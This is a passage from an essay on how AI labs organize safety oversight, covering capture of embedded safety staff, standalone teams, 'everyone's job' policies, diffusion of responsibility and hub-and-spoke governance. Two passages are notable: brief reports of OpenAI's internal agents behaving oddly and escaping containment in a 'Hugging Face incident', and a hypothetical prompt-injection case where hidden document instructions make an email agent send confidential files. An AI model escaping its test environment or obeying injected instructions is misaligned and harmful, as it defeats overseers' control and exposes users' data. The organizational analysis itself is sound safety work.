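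OpenAI's central claim, that safety staff now have an earlier and more direct role, also remains unproven. It describes what Chen intended, but the company has not traced a particular training decision to the merger, and neither the August pause nor the later shelving of a planned model establishes such a link.

The August pause also has at least one plausible cause unrelated to the merger. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, credited the company with a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and argued that even more of its researchers would have left without the pause. If so, part of the safety staff's influence came from their ability to resign, which they would have had whoever they reported to.

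## How embedded safety staff come to share their host team's view

A safety researcher who joins a post-training team brings standards from elsewhere, such as how often a model can cheat before the problem is serious. A year later, the researcher may judge most things the way the team's engineers do, even though nobody asked them to change their mind. Gradually adopting the host team's goals and judgments in this way is called capture, a term from the study of government regulators, who sometimes end up serving the industry they oversee. Capture is hard to detect because it doesn't require bribery or even bad faith.

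### Where the pressure comes from

The host team's manager usually writes the embedded researcher's performance review. Suppose the researcher raises eight concerns in a year. The team fixes seven within a day, but the eighth delays a launch by two weeks. The manager may sincerely remember the researcher as the person who held up the launch, and the researcher will get a smaller raise as a result. The next year, the researcher describes a similar problem as "worth revisiting after release", having written "do not release until we fix this" about the earlier one.

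The host team also controls most of what the researcher knows. Engineers decide which plans to mention and what their dashboards measure. If an objection has made them work a weekend, they may finish the next plan before showing it to anyone, and the researcher will then raise concerns late. Even a researcher with full access sees mainly this team's failures and may come to think that many failures is normal.

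Safety researchers who work with a team every day grow loyal to it. After a few months, a researcher might know that the engineer who wrote a faulty reward function has worked three weekends in a row. Reporting the fault to the head of safety seems unkind, so the researcher mentions it to the engineer over lunch instead. This is often the better choice, because the engineer fixes the reward function that afternoon. But sometimes the engineer doesn't fix it, the researcher lets it go, and the head of safety never hears about it.

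Teams also measure success by launches. Releases and improvements in test scores are much easier to count than harms a safety researcher prevented. A researcher who wants to show a good year's work will describe it as help with launches, and may start choosing work that fits that description.

An honest researcher can come to share the host team's view without noticing. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks, and each new release cheats 20% more often than the one before. A researcher who compares each release only with the last will never see an alarming jump, but after six more releases the rate is almost 3%. The researcher has also learned a lot in that time, including that some early worries were exaggerated, and both this learning and the drift toward the team's view feel like becoming more realistic.

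The outward signs are ambiguous for the same reason, so a lab would have to check what lies behind them.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | A check the lab could make |
|---|---|---|
| Softer wording | The researcher has learned which problems are minor | Have outside specialists rate the same problems without seeing the researcher's ratings |
| Concerns raised later | The team now settles its plans later | Compare the date of each concern with the date of the first written plan |
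| Fewer escalations | The team fixes more problems itself | Take a sample of problems that stayed within the team and see whether anyone fixed them |

### Risk managers and controllers

Banks have more experience with this problem than AI labs do. In *Managing Risks* (Harvard Business Review, 2012), Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes explain that a single deal can dramatically change an investment bank's risks, so risk managers need to work beside the people making the deals. JP Morgan Private Bank adopted this arrangement in 2007, with embedded risk managers who reported both to business executives and to an independent central risk function. One of them, Gregoriy Zhikarev, described portfolio managers who brought him three trades that all added to the same type of risk. He said that nine times out of ten the manager had not wanted that, and they redesigned the trades together.

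Kaplan and Mikes think the main danger is that embedded risk managers "go native", joining the inner circle of the unit's leaders and becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners". Preventing this is the job of the senior risk officer and ultimately of the chief executive, who sets the tone for the company.

Kaplan and Mikes base their warning on observing companies, and they don't estimate how often risk managers go native or how long it takes. Their example is JP Morgan's Private Bank. After the article went to press, JP Morgan revealed significant trading losses at one of its units, as Harvard Business Review's editors noted in a later version. The losses were in the bank's Chief Investment Office, so they are little evidence of whether risk managers at the Private Bank had gone native.

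Researchers have measured the problem more directly among business-unit controllers, the finance staff who work inside a company's divisions. These controllers help local managers make decisions, but they also have to give headquarters accurate figures about the division. They often sit on the division's management team. Rouwelaar, Bots and De Loo (2017) point out that stressing either role can make a controller less effective in the other. Discussing experiments on this conflict, accounting researcher Frank Hartmann suggests that social relationships with local managers may reduce a controller's independence. *Why Controllers Compromise on their Fiduciary Duties* (Eskenazi et al., 2016) cites earlier studies that found controllers may be inclined to misreport under pressure from their unit's managers.

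Maas and Matějka (2009), in *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, argued that making controllers answer more to headquarters could backfire. They developed the argument from earlier research and field interviews, then surveyed 134 controllers to test whether those whose jobs put more emphasis on the duty to headquarters were under more strain, in the form of role conflict (facing incompatible demands) and role ambiguity (being unsure what the job requires).

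Controllers whose jobs put more emphasis on their responsibility to headquarters had more role conflict and role ambiguity, and both were related to misreporting of data in the business unit. Maas and Matějka suggest that a controller under this strain may become more tolerant of misreporting. But a survey taken at one time can't establish the direction of cause, because headquarters may emphasize that responsibility more in divisions whose figures it already distrusts. Even if central control does cause some misreporting, the survey doesn't show that this harm outweighs the benefits.

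A head of safety could easily create the same strain by asking an embedded researcher for a weekly report on the host team's failings. The engineers would soon treat the researcher as an informant and share less. The researcher would then have an incentive to write vague reports, since these best satisfy the head of safety without annoying the engineers. Katz and Allen's more encouraging results on dual reporting came from research projects in which both managers generally wanted the product to work.

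### Inspectors who have to move

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they work every day among the people they inspect. To keep inspectors objective, it has long limited their assignments at one plant to seven years. An inspector who stays too long may become too close to the plant's staff and too used to its way of doing things.

These inspectors have much more protection than embedded safety staff. The government employs them, sets their pay and promotes them, and they gain nothing when a plant restarts on schedule. The commission still makes experienced inspectors move because it considers familiarity a danger. Taking pay decisions away from product managers may therefore not be enough to prevent capture at a lab.

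A seven-year limit is too long for an AI lab. A model team that releases every six weeks would launch about 60 times in that period, and a researcher might feel like a full member of the team after five launches. The regulator also chose seven years by judgment, not by measuring how quickly inspectors lose their objectivity.

### What ethics staff risk

Closer evidence comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, for which Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology company workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get ethics onto the agenda of teams that organized their work around launches. Their companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to express in metrics. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on to learn about products and persuade colleagues.

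Without firm company procedures to back them, these workers personally took on much of the risk of raising a problem. Someone might have to rely on argument alone to delay a colleague's launch, and could then lose that colleague's goodwill or hurt their own career. The risk was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds. These risks give people a reason to stay silent even when they still see the problem clearly.

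This kind of silence is different from capture, although a manager would have trouble telling them apart. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed could still describe what was wrong, so they had evidently not fully adopted their teams' views. Someone who had would probably report no conflict. Fear is therefore likely to be easier to detect than capture in interviews and staff surveys, and a team whose safety researcher is content may deserve a closer look. But fear can turn into capture, because people who repeatedly keep quiet about a problem have a reason to decide that it was never very serious.

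### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) places all three on the safety team, so this was not a case of a product manager removing an embedded critic. The dismissals are still relevant to capture because they may have changed what other safety staff feel able to say.

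OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

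The three gave their version in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during that work. He said separately that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

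Wang's case involved an executive's email inbox, which she had access to for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they deny being the source of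 a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model.

The public record does not show what the three researchers sent to whom, which written rule each of them broke, or whether using disappearing messages was itself a violation. The letter mentions another rumor, about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking it to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared and why it was a firing offense.

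A lab has good reason to dismiss someone who leaks the design of a model. It also needs some staff to talk frankly with outside investigators, and Korbak says this was his job. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether he leaked a design or was doing that job. Either way, the dismissals may make the remaining staff more cautious, because people who don't know what they are allowed to say tend to say less than they could. So far, the main evidence of this effect comes from the dismissed researchers, who wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but the company included METR among its on-site assessors in November.

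### Remedies and their costs

If the head of safety sets an embedded researcher's pay, the host manager can't directly punish an objection. But the host manager still knows the researcher's work best, so the head of safety has to ask for their opinion, which brings back some of the pressure not to object. The lab could limit this by asking factual questions, such as which problems the researcher found and when, instead of asking for an overall rating. Maas and Matějka's results are a reason to also write down what the researcher owes each manager, since a researcher with two bosses and no clear priorities is likely to feel the same conflict that the controllers did.

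Rotation weakens loyalty and gives the host team someone with fresh standards, but it also loses knowledge. If a new researcher needs three months to learn a team's code and habits, that takes up an eighth of a two-year posting but half of a six-month one. The lab can reduce the loss by having the old and new researchers overlap for a few weeks, though the old one may also pass on the team's excuses. Researchers also need somewhere to go between postings, and a lab without a central safety team can only move them from one host team to another.

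A protected route lets a researcher take a concern past the host manager without risking their job. The lab has to name who will receive the concern and state what information the researcher may share, including with outsiders. The dismissed OpenAI researchers asked for clear rules on sharing information. Anonymity offers little protection in a team with only one safety specialist, since everyone will guess who complained. Some complaints will also be mistaken, and investigating them takes time. The larger limitation is that researchers who have adopted the host team's view have no concern to report, so a protected route mainly helps those who are afraid to raise one.

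Reviewers from another team can find problems that the embedded researcher no longer sees. But outside review takes up scarce specialists' time, and the reviewers know less about the model and may be unpopular with engineers who have to explain everything again. *Managing Risks* describes a strong form of outside review at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds space probes. Its risk review board challenges the engineers' designs and has authority over budgets. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while an entirely new component could need 50% to 75%. The laboratory has deferred or canceled projects that couldn't cover their reserves.

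An AI lab could do this with time. If reviewers require a 50% reserve for an eight-week post-training run that uses a new kind of reward, the plan has four spare weeks. An embedded researcher can then ask for two more weeks of tests without delaying the launch, which makes it much easier to object. The drawback is that executives racing competitors will be tempted to treat every unused reserve as proof that the next one can be smaller.

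A company can also keep both embedded and independent risk managers, as the one in the case study *Stepping into the unknown* did. The independent group can then question work that the embedded staff have come to accept, but the company has to pay for both.

### Can executives capture a standalone team?

Defenders of embedding can fairly reply that a standalone team faces similar pressure from executives, even with no product managers involved. Executives set the team's budget, choose its head and decide whether it will exist next year. A head of safety who needs more chips may avoid research that embarrasses the company, or may delay an unwelcome report until after the budget meeting. The team's researchers will learn which projects get approved and start proposing similar ones.

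Embedding tends to produce scattered gaps, while a standalone team is more exposed to a single failure at the top. Suppose a lab has eight embedded researchers, each with a one-in-four chance of capture. On average, two of the eight teams will have no independent critic. If the cases were unrelated, the chance of all eight researchers being captured would be about 1 in 65,000. But the cases are related, because all eight work under the same chief executive and hear about the same dismissals. In a standalone team, if the head has the same one-in-four chance of capture, that one capture can weaken every report that leaves the team.

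A standalone team still protects its members from the most frequent pressure. A product lead with a launch in three weeks thinks about an embedded researcher's objection every day, while the executive who funds a separate team may think about safety once a quarter. Researchers in a separate team can at least write down an honest finding before anyone with a deadline sees it, and a written finding is harder to suppress than an unstated doubt.

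Clear judgment does not guarantee a good decision at either level. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to the House letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives replied, Constantin reports, that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had kept their independent judgment, but the executives overruled them.

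The remedies for a standalone team are much the same, but at board level. The board could set the safety budget for two years at a time, require its own consent before the chief executive dismisses the head of safety, and meet with that person without other executives present. With a two-year budget, Superalignment would not have had to request compute every quarter. But such a budget would also protect a team that was doing poor work, and part-time directors would find it hard to tell whether the team's work was good.

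## When safety is declared every team's job

A standalone safety team can end up serving executives' interests, and specialists embedded in a product team can end up serving that team's. A lab might respond by making safety every team's job. The engineer who designs a reward then has to ask what bad behavior it could encourage, and the product manager who sets a launch date has to ask whether the model is ready.

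### The case for the policy

The people who build a system usually know it best. An engineer who has spent two months on a reward for coding tasks remembers which tests were unreliable and which results looked odd, details that a reviewer from another team lacks. Engineers also make too many decisions for specialists to check. Suppose a lab has 400 engineers, each of whom makes five choices a week that could change how a model behaves. If 20 safety specialists can each examine ten choices a week, they see 200 out of 2,000. The other 90% depend on the engineers' own judgment, however the lab is organized.

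A separate department may make that judgment worse. Engineers who expect a safety team to test the model later have less reason to look for problems now, and some will stop thinking about safety at all. The department may also have no real power, in which case everyone relies on a check that rarely stops anything.

In February 2026, Elon Musk defended his AI company, xAI, after The Verge reported that its new organization chart did not mention a safety team. He replied on X that "everyone's job is safety. It's not some fake department with no power", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team either, and that they make the safest car and the safest rocket.

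The complaint that safety departments are powerless has some basis, since OpenAI's Superalignment team had famous leaders and still could not get the compute it asked for. But a chief executive who thinks a safety team is powerless can give it power. Mowshowitz also objects that security, recruiting and cost control are in a sense everyone's job too, and companies still employ specialists in them.

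### Safety staff at Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla does have safety staff. According to Teslarati's *Tesla outlines plan to become safest car factory in the world*, Laurie Shelby joined in October 2017 as vice president for environmental, health and safety. The trade magazine SHP reported that Musk once told employees in a letter that he was "meeting with the safety team every week". That team worked on factory injuries, though, and Musk's post was about product safety, so he could reply that he meant something else.

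That reply would not work well for SpaceX. Mowshowitz writes, without giving a source, that the company has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team. SpaceX has also had a vice president of build and flight reliability, Bill Gerstenmaier, who used to run human spaceflight at NASA.

Both companies also answer to outside specialists. NASA examined SpaceX's Dragon capsule for years before certifying it in 2020 for regular flights with astronauts, and US regulators can order a carmaker to recall its cars. AI models face far fewer such checks. The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than Musk's, that engineers can do much of the safety work when outsiders set requirements and test whether the engineers have met them. Musk may partly agree, since in July 2026 he called for leading AI companies to review each other's most advanced models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,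 *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

SpaceX's record on injuries to its own workers is less reassuring. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries there, including amputations and a death, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Carrier Management (2023) describes how Lonnie LeBlanc and his co-workers had to move foam insulation but had no straps to tie it down. LeBlanc sat on the load, and the wind blew him off the truck, killing him. Federal inspectors found that SpaceX had failed to protect him from a clear hazard. Travis Carson, a former employee quoted in the trade magazine ISHN, summed up the company's approach as "We'll let you decide what's safe for you", which he said meant nobody was accountable.

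Injuries on the ground show that the same company can be very careful about one kind of safety and leave another to the judgment of whichever workers are present. They don't disprove Musk's claim about the rocket. SpaceX has defended its safety record and says it provides extensive training.

### Allegations about xAI

xAI used to have someone in charge of safety, at least on paper. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder, led both research and safety until he announced on February 10, 2026, that he was leaving, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported. Musk then divided the company into four groups, for the Grok chatbot, video, coding and AI agents, according to Oreskovic (2026). None of them was a safety group.

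Two former xAI employees spoke anonymously to The Verge about the company. One called safety "a dead org" and said that Grok had turned toward sexual content partly because xAI had let its safety team go. By this account, little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as images of child abuse. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* also includes the remark, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

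Former employees may have grievances, and outsiders can't check most of this, but some of the consequences were public. In late 2025 users flooded X with sexual images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. Nolan reported that, after some delay and under pressure from governments, xAI said it had changed the chatbot to block such images.

On June 9, 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company and SpaceX. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and is now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, disregarded this and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. He also says he had complained repeatedly to his supervisors, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired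 for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

If Kim is right, the chief executive wanted safety tests and did not get them because a manager between him and the engineers had other priorities. Kim had no separate head of safety to turn to, since Ba held both jobs. An every-team policy creates the same problem throughout a company, because each manager is responsible for the work and also judges objections to it. But the events in the lawsuit happened before Musk announced the policy, so they are evidence about the company that adopted it, not about the policy's effects.

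### Everybody's job and nobody's

Manufacturers had the same argument about quality in the 1950s. Armand Feigenbaum, who managed quality control at General Electric, published "Total Quality Control" in Harvard Business Review in 1956. He accepted the first half of Musk's argument. Designers, buyers, machine operators and salespeople all affect whether a product is good, so quality is everybody's job. But he warned that when everybody is responsible for quality, nobody may end up taking responsibility for it.

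Feigenbaum wanted companies to keep each person responsible for their own part and also employ quality specialists to support them and oversee the whole. He based this on industry experience and did not test it. Twelve years later, two psychologists measured a problem similar to the one he had described.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in New York talk about college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices were recordings. In one, a young man mentioned that he sometimes had seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until his microphone cut out. The students could not talk to one another during the seizure or find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

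| People who could help, including the student | Number of students | Share who went for help before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

This is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when many people could act. The students who stayed in their rooms were worried about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so a campaign to make them care more would probably have achieved little.

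The victim needed only one helper, however. If two people each have a 62% chance of going for help and decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.38², or about 86%. For five people at 31% each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The victim was therefore about as likely to get help with five bystanders as with one. By the same reasoning, a lab with 400 people who could report a fault may be hardly safer than a lab with one person who knows that nobody else will report it.

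### Silence at work

Reporting a fault to a manager is less urgent than helping someone who is choking, and it can damage a career. Insiya Hussain, Rui Shu and colleagues studied this kind of reporting in *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019). They surveyed employees and managers in a company, then ran two experiments that varied whether participants believed others had the same information.

Employees were less likely to raise a problem with a manager when they thought their colleagues also knew about it, because they felt less personally responsible for raising it. This was especially so when those colleagues got on well with the manager, since an employee could assume that someone with easier access would mention it. A manager who gets on well with the team may therefore hear less than expected about problems the whole team knows about.

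The survey alone could not show what caused people to stay silent, since well-known problems may differ from obscure ones in other ways. The experiments address that objection, but their participants had less to lose than an engineer who might delay a launch.

People can also believe that a problem belongs to someone at another stage of the work. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Engineers usually build AI systems from parts made by others, then pass their own work on to people whose uses of it they may never see. The interviewees often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer. They expected the person before or after them in the chain to answer them, or left the work to lower-status colleagues.

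These engineers were often partly right. Someone who writes a general face-recognition tool can't know every product that will use it. In a lab, a data engineer may say that post-training will correct bad behavior, while the post-training engineer says the behavior came from the data. An every-team policy requires both of them to worry about the behavior but doesn't settle which of them has to fix it.

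### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple mathematical version of this problem in 1985, called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* people know about a fault. If at least one reports it, each of them gets a benefit *b*. Whoever reports it loses something worth *c*, such as a free weekend or a manager's goodwill, and *c* is smaller than *b*. A lone witness will report the fault, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero.

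With more witnesses, each would prefer that someone else did it. Let *q* be the chance that any one person stays silent. A person who reports gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who stays silent gets *b* only if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people reports, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. If reporting paid better, everyone would report, and then each of them would gain by leaving it to the others. If silence paid better, nobody would report, and then any one of them would gain by speaking up. So the two choices have to be equally good:

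*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*.

The chance that all *n* people stay silent is *q*^*n*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The table shows the results when the cost of reporting is a fifth of the benefit.

| People who know | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
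| 100 | 2% | 20% |

The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone knows about the fault, has the same amount to lose by reporting it and to gain from a fix, cares only about their own interests, and decides without talking to the others. It also assumes that each person is equally likely to report and that one report is enough to fix the problem. Real engineers talk to each other, and some would report a fault even if doing so hurt them badly.

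Experiments confirm only part of the prediction. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game for money in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the table, the outcome in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew. A defender of the every-team policy can therefore fairly point out that the evidence that individuals do less in larger groups is much stronger than the evidence that larger groups get worse results.

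How much a person loses by reporting may matter more than how many people could report. If that loss rises from a fifth of the benefit to half, the formula gives a 46% chance that ten people all stay silent. If it falls to a twentieth, the chance is under 4%, about the same as for two people when the loss is a fifth. A company where people survive "by shutting up" has raised the loss, and making more people responsible will do little to offset that.

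The game also has a better solution, in which one particular person always reports and the others never do. Nobody gains by changing their behavior, and the fault always gets reported. Choosing that person is hard because everyone would prefer it to be someone else. A lab can solve this by naming an owner.

An owner may still stay silent if they personally stand to lose more than they gain by reporting a problem. That could easily happen with AI, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm do not work at the lab. The lab then has to make reporting worthwhile for the owner, for example by counting it in a performance review.

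### A warning that did not travel

A lab with dedicated safety and security teams can also lose track of who is responsible, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not identify which team noticed the agents' odd behavior in late May or whom that team told, if anyone. The company acknowledges that the leaders who handled the server outage in early July did not know about or understand what was happening.

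On-call staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They normally have to decide whether something is an emergency that night. It may have been nobody's job to ask whether the June alert was related to what another team had seen a month earlier.

Diffusion of responsibility is only one possible explanation. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment all knew that someone was in danger, while OpenAI's staff may not have realized that the behavior was serious. If so, they stayed quiet because they saw nothing urgent to report, not because they expected a colleague to do it. Outside investigators could not settle the question because OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the first warning, as Jackson and Ford (2026) note in *The report into OpenAI’s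 escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

OpenAI did have a written procedure at about that time. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, refers to an incident response plan with steps for judging a problem's severity and notifying the right teams. The company expects to learn of some incidents from employee reports. In August OpenAI said it was strengthening both the plan and "how we put it into practice", which suggests that the written steps had not been enough.

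A rule about whom to tell would have helped with the May warning, but it would not have helped the two employees whom executives had overruled about monitoring. They e-mailed top executives directly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

OpenAI's new rules are meant to establish when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The rule about restarting could be especially useful. If one person had needed to approve restarting the evaluations in July, that person would have had a reason to ask what caused the outage.

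### Rules that require an owner

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies that sign it show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. The code divides this responsibility into four parts and suggests who could take each one.

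| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company handles risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Confirming that the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

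The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes the executives who build the models responsible for the risks, which reflects the best argument for the every-team policy. Those executives assign parts of the job to managers below them. But the chapter also requires an executive who isn't responsible for building or launching the models, and it requires the company to give everyone with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and compute. Musk's xAI signed the chapter in 2025, so it has promised more than making safety everyone's job. In its draft risk framework from February 2025, xAI had also said it intended to designate risk owners.

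OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy the code. It makes one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for complying with the EU code. OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. The public document covers four risks (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) but does not name an owner for any of them, so an employee worried about loss of control would not learn from it whom to call. OpenAI may have named owners in internal documents, since the code asks companies to publish only a summary.

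The procedure for changing the framework also has a small volunteer's dilemma. The Safety Advisory Group, five named officeholders and the executive leadership can each propose a change, but none of them has to. OpenAI limits the problem by requiring an assessment at least once a year and putting its legal department in charge of the process.

Naming an office works only while someone holds it. The five officeholders include the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness. Within about two months of publication, the head of safety systems had announced he was leaving, and OpenAI was soon disputing reports that the preparedness team no longer existed.

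The rules also don't cover some models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin when a company puts the model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was only for internal research. OpenAI's framework covers internal models in some cases, but a lab that wants every experimental model to have an owner will have to write that rule itself.

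A short rule could make one engineer the owner of containment for a whole program of tests, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Anyone who saw an agent do something the test environment should prevent would have to tell the owner, who would have to reply in writing within a day and could stop the run. Under this rule, the same person at OpenAI would have received the reports from May, June and July. If the job had changed hands every week, as on-call duty often does, three different people would have received them.

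Naming an owner brings back Musk's worry that everyone else will stop thinking about safety. The lab can reduce this risk by keeping everyone responsible for noticing and reporting problems, while the owner decides what to do about them. This is roughly what Feigenbaum recommended for quality. The owner also needs the authority to stop a run, even one that executives want to finish on time. Without it, the owner can only send the kind of e-mail that OpenAI's two employees sent, and will probably get the blame if something goes wrong.

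## Central safety teams with staff in other teams

A hub-and-spoke lab divides safety work much as Feigenbaum wanted companies to divide quality control. The central team writes standards, builds shared tools and employs experts whom no single team could justify hiring. A standard might require an AI agent to ask the user before doing anything it can't undo. A shared tool could test every new version of an agent against that rule, so that each team doesn't have to write its own test. The experts might include two people who can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone grow a pathogen, and who answer questions from six model teams.

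Local safety staff decide how a standard applies to a particular product, which often takes judgment. For example, they may have to decide whether an agent can "undo" an e-mail that the mail program lets users recall for 30 seconds. They tell the central team when a tool keeps raising false alarms or a rule makes no sense for their product. They also refer cases they can't settle to the central team, and the arrangement is most likely to fail at this step.

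### A dispute on its way up

Suppose a product team is building an agent that reads a user's documents and sends email. Testers complain that it asks for approval 40 times a day, so the team wants to let it email the user's colleagues without asking. The team's assigned safety specialist objects that an attacker could hide instructions in a document, and the agent might follow them and send confidential files to a colleague's hacked account.

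The specialist first talks to the product lead. They may settle the matter in ten minutes. But the specialist may also drop it for a bad reason, either because the lead promises to look at it after launch or because the specialist wants to save goodwill for a more serious problem. If that happens, the central team never learns that the question came up.

If the specialist does refer the case, it joins a queue for the central team's one expert on hidden instructions. If other teams refer five cases a week and the expert can finish four, the queue grows by one case a week, and after 13 weeks a new case waits more than three weeks. Meanwhile, the engineers keep building the product around the feature they expect to ship.

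The expert eventually attacks the agent and finds that hidden instructions work in 3 of 100 attempts. As a compromise, the central team proposes letting the agent send plain messages freely but requiring approval for attachments. The product lead replies that customers mainly want the agent for sending attachments. Neither side manages the other, so the dispute stays unresolved until someone takes it to an executive or committee above both. A head of safety who has already fought two launches that quarter may be reluctant to escalate a third.

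The committee meets once a month. At the first meeting it asks for more data, and at the second it accepts the compromise. The central team still has to write the decision into the standard, or the next team with an e-mail agent will start the same argument again.

The outcome also depends on whether the product team may launch while it waits. If it can, every delay helps the product lead, and the committee may have to take a feature away from customers. If it can't, a slow central team can block products that nobody has judged unsafe. A lab could reduce both problems by setting a deadline for each stage, such as five working days, after which the case automatically moves up to the next stage.

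### Microsoft's system

In its training material, Microsoft describes its AI governance as a hub-and-spoke system. The system covers everything the company calls responsible AI, from fairness to cyberattacks. Much of it deals with products built on finished models, so it is only a partial guide for a lab that wants to influence model training.

Microsoft's central team is the Office of Responsible AI. Created in 2019, it writes the company's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* explains how a new rule reaches engineers. The office develops the rule with researchers, engineers and lawyers while a separate engineering team builds the tools and writes the technical instructions. The two teams then introduce the rule, tools and instructions to the product teams before the rule takes effect.

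Each large division at Microsoft has a corporate vice president who is accountable for following the rules, a lead who runs the process, and "champions" who help individual teams. The World Economic Forum's *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020) describes champions as experts whom colleagues can go to for advice, help, or to escalate a problem. The vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

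Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes how the company's IT division reviews a project. During design, the engineers register the project in an internal tool and identify the champion who should review it. Before release, they submit much more detail about its data, possible harms and safeguards. Experts from the central office, security, privacy and other teams join the review if the project uses generative AI or counts as a sensitive use.

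A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get care first would qualify. Product teams must report such uses to the central office, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Microsoft says it has declined to build or deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

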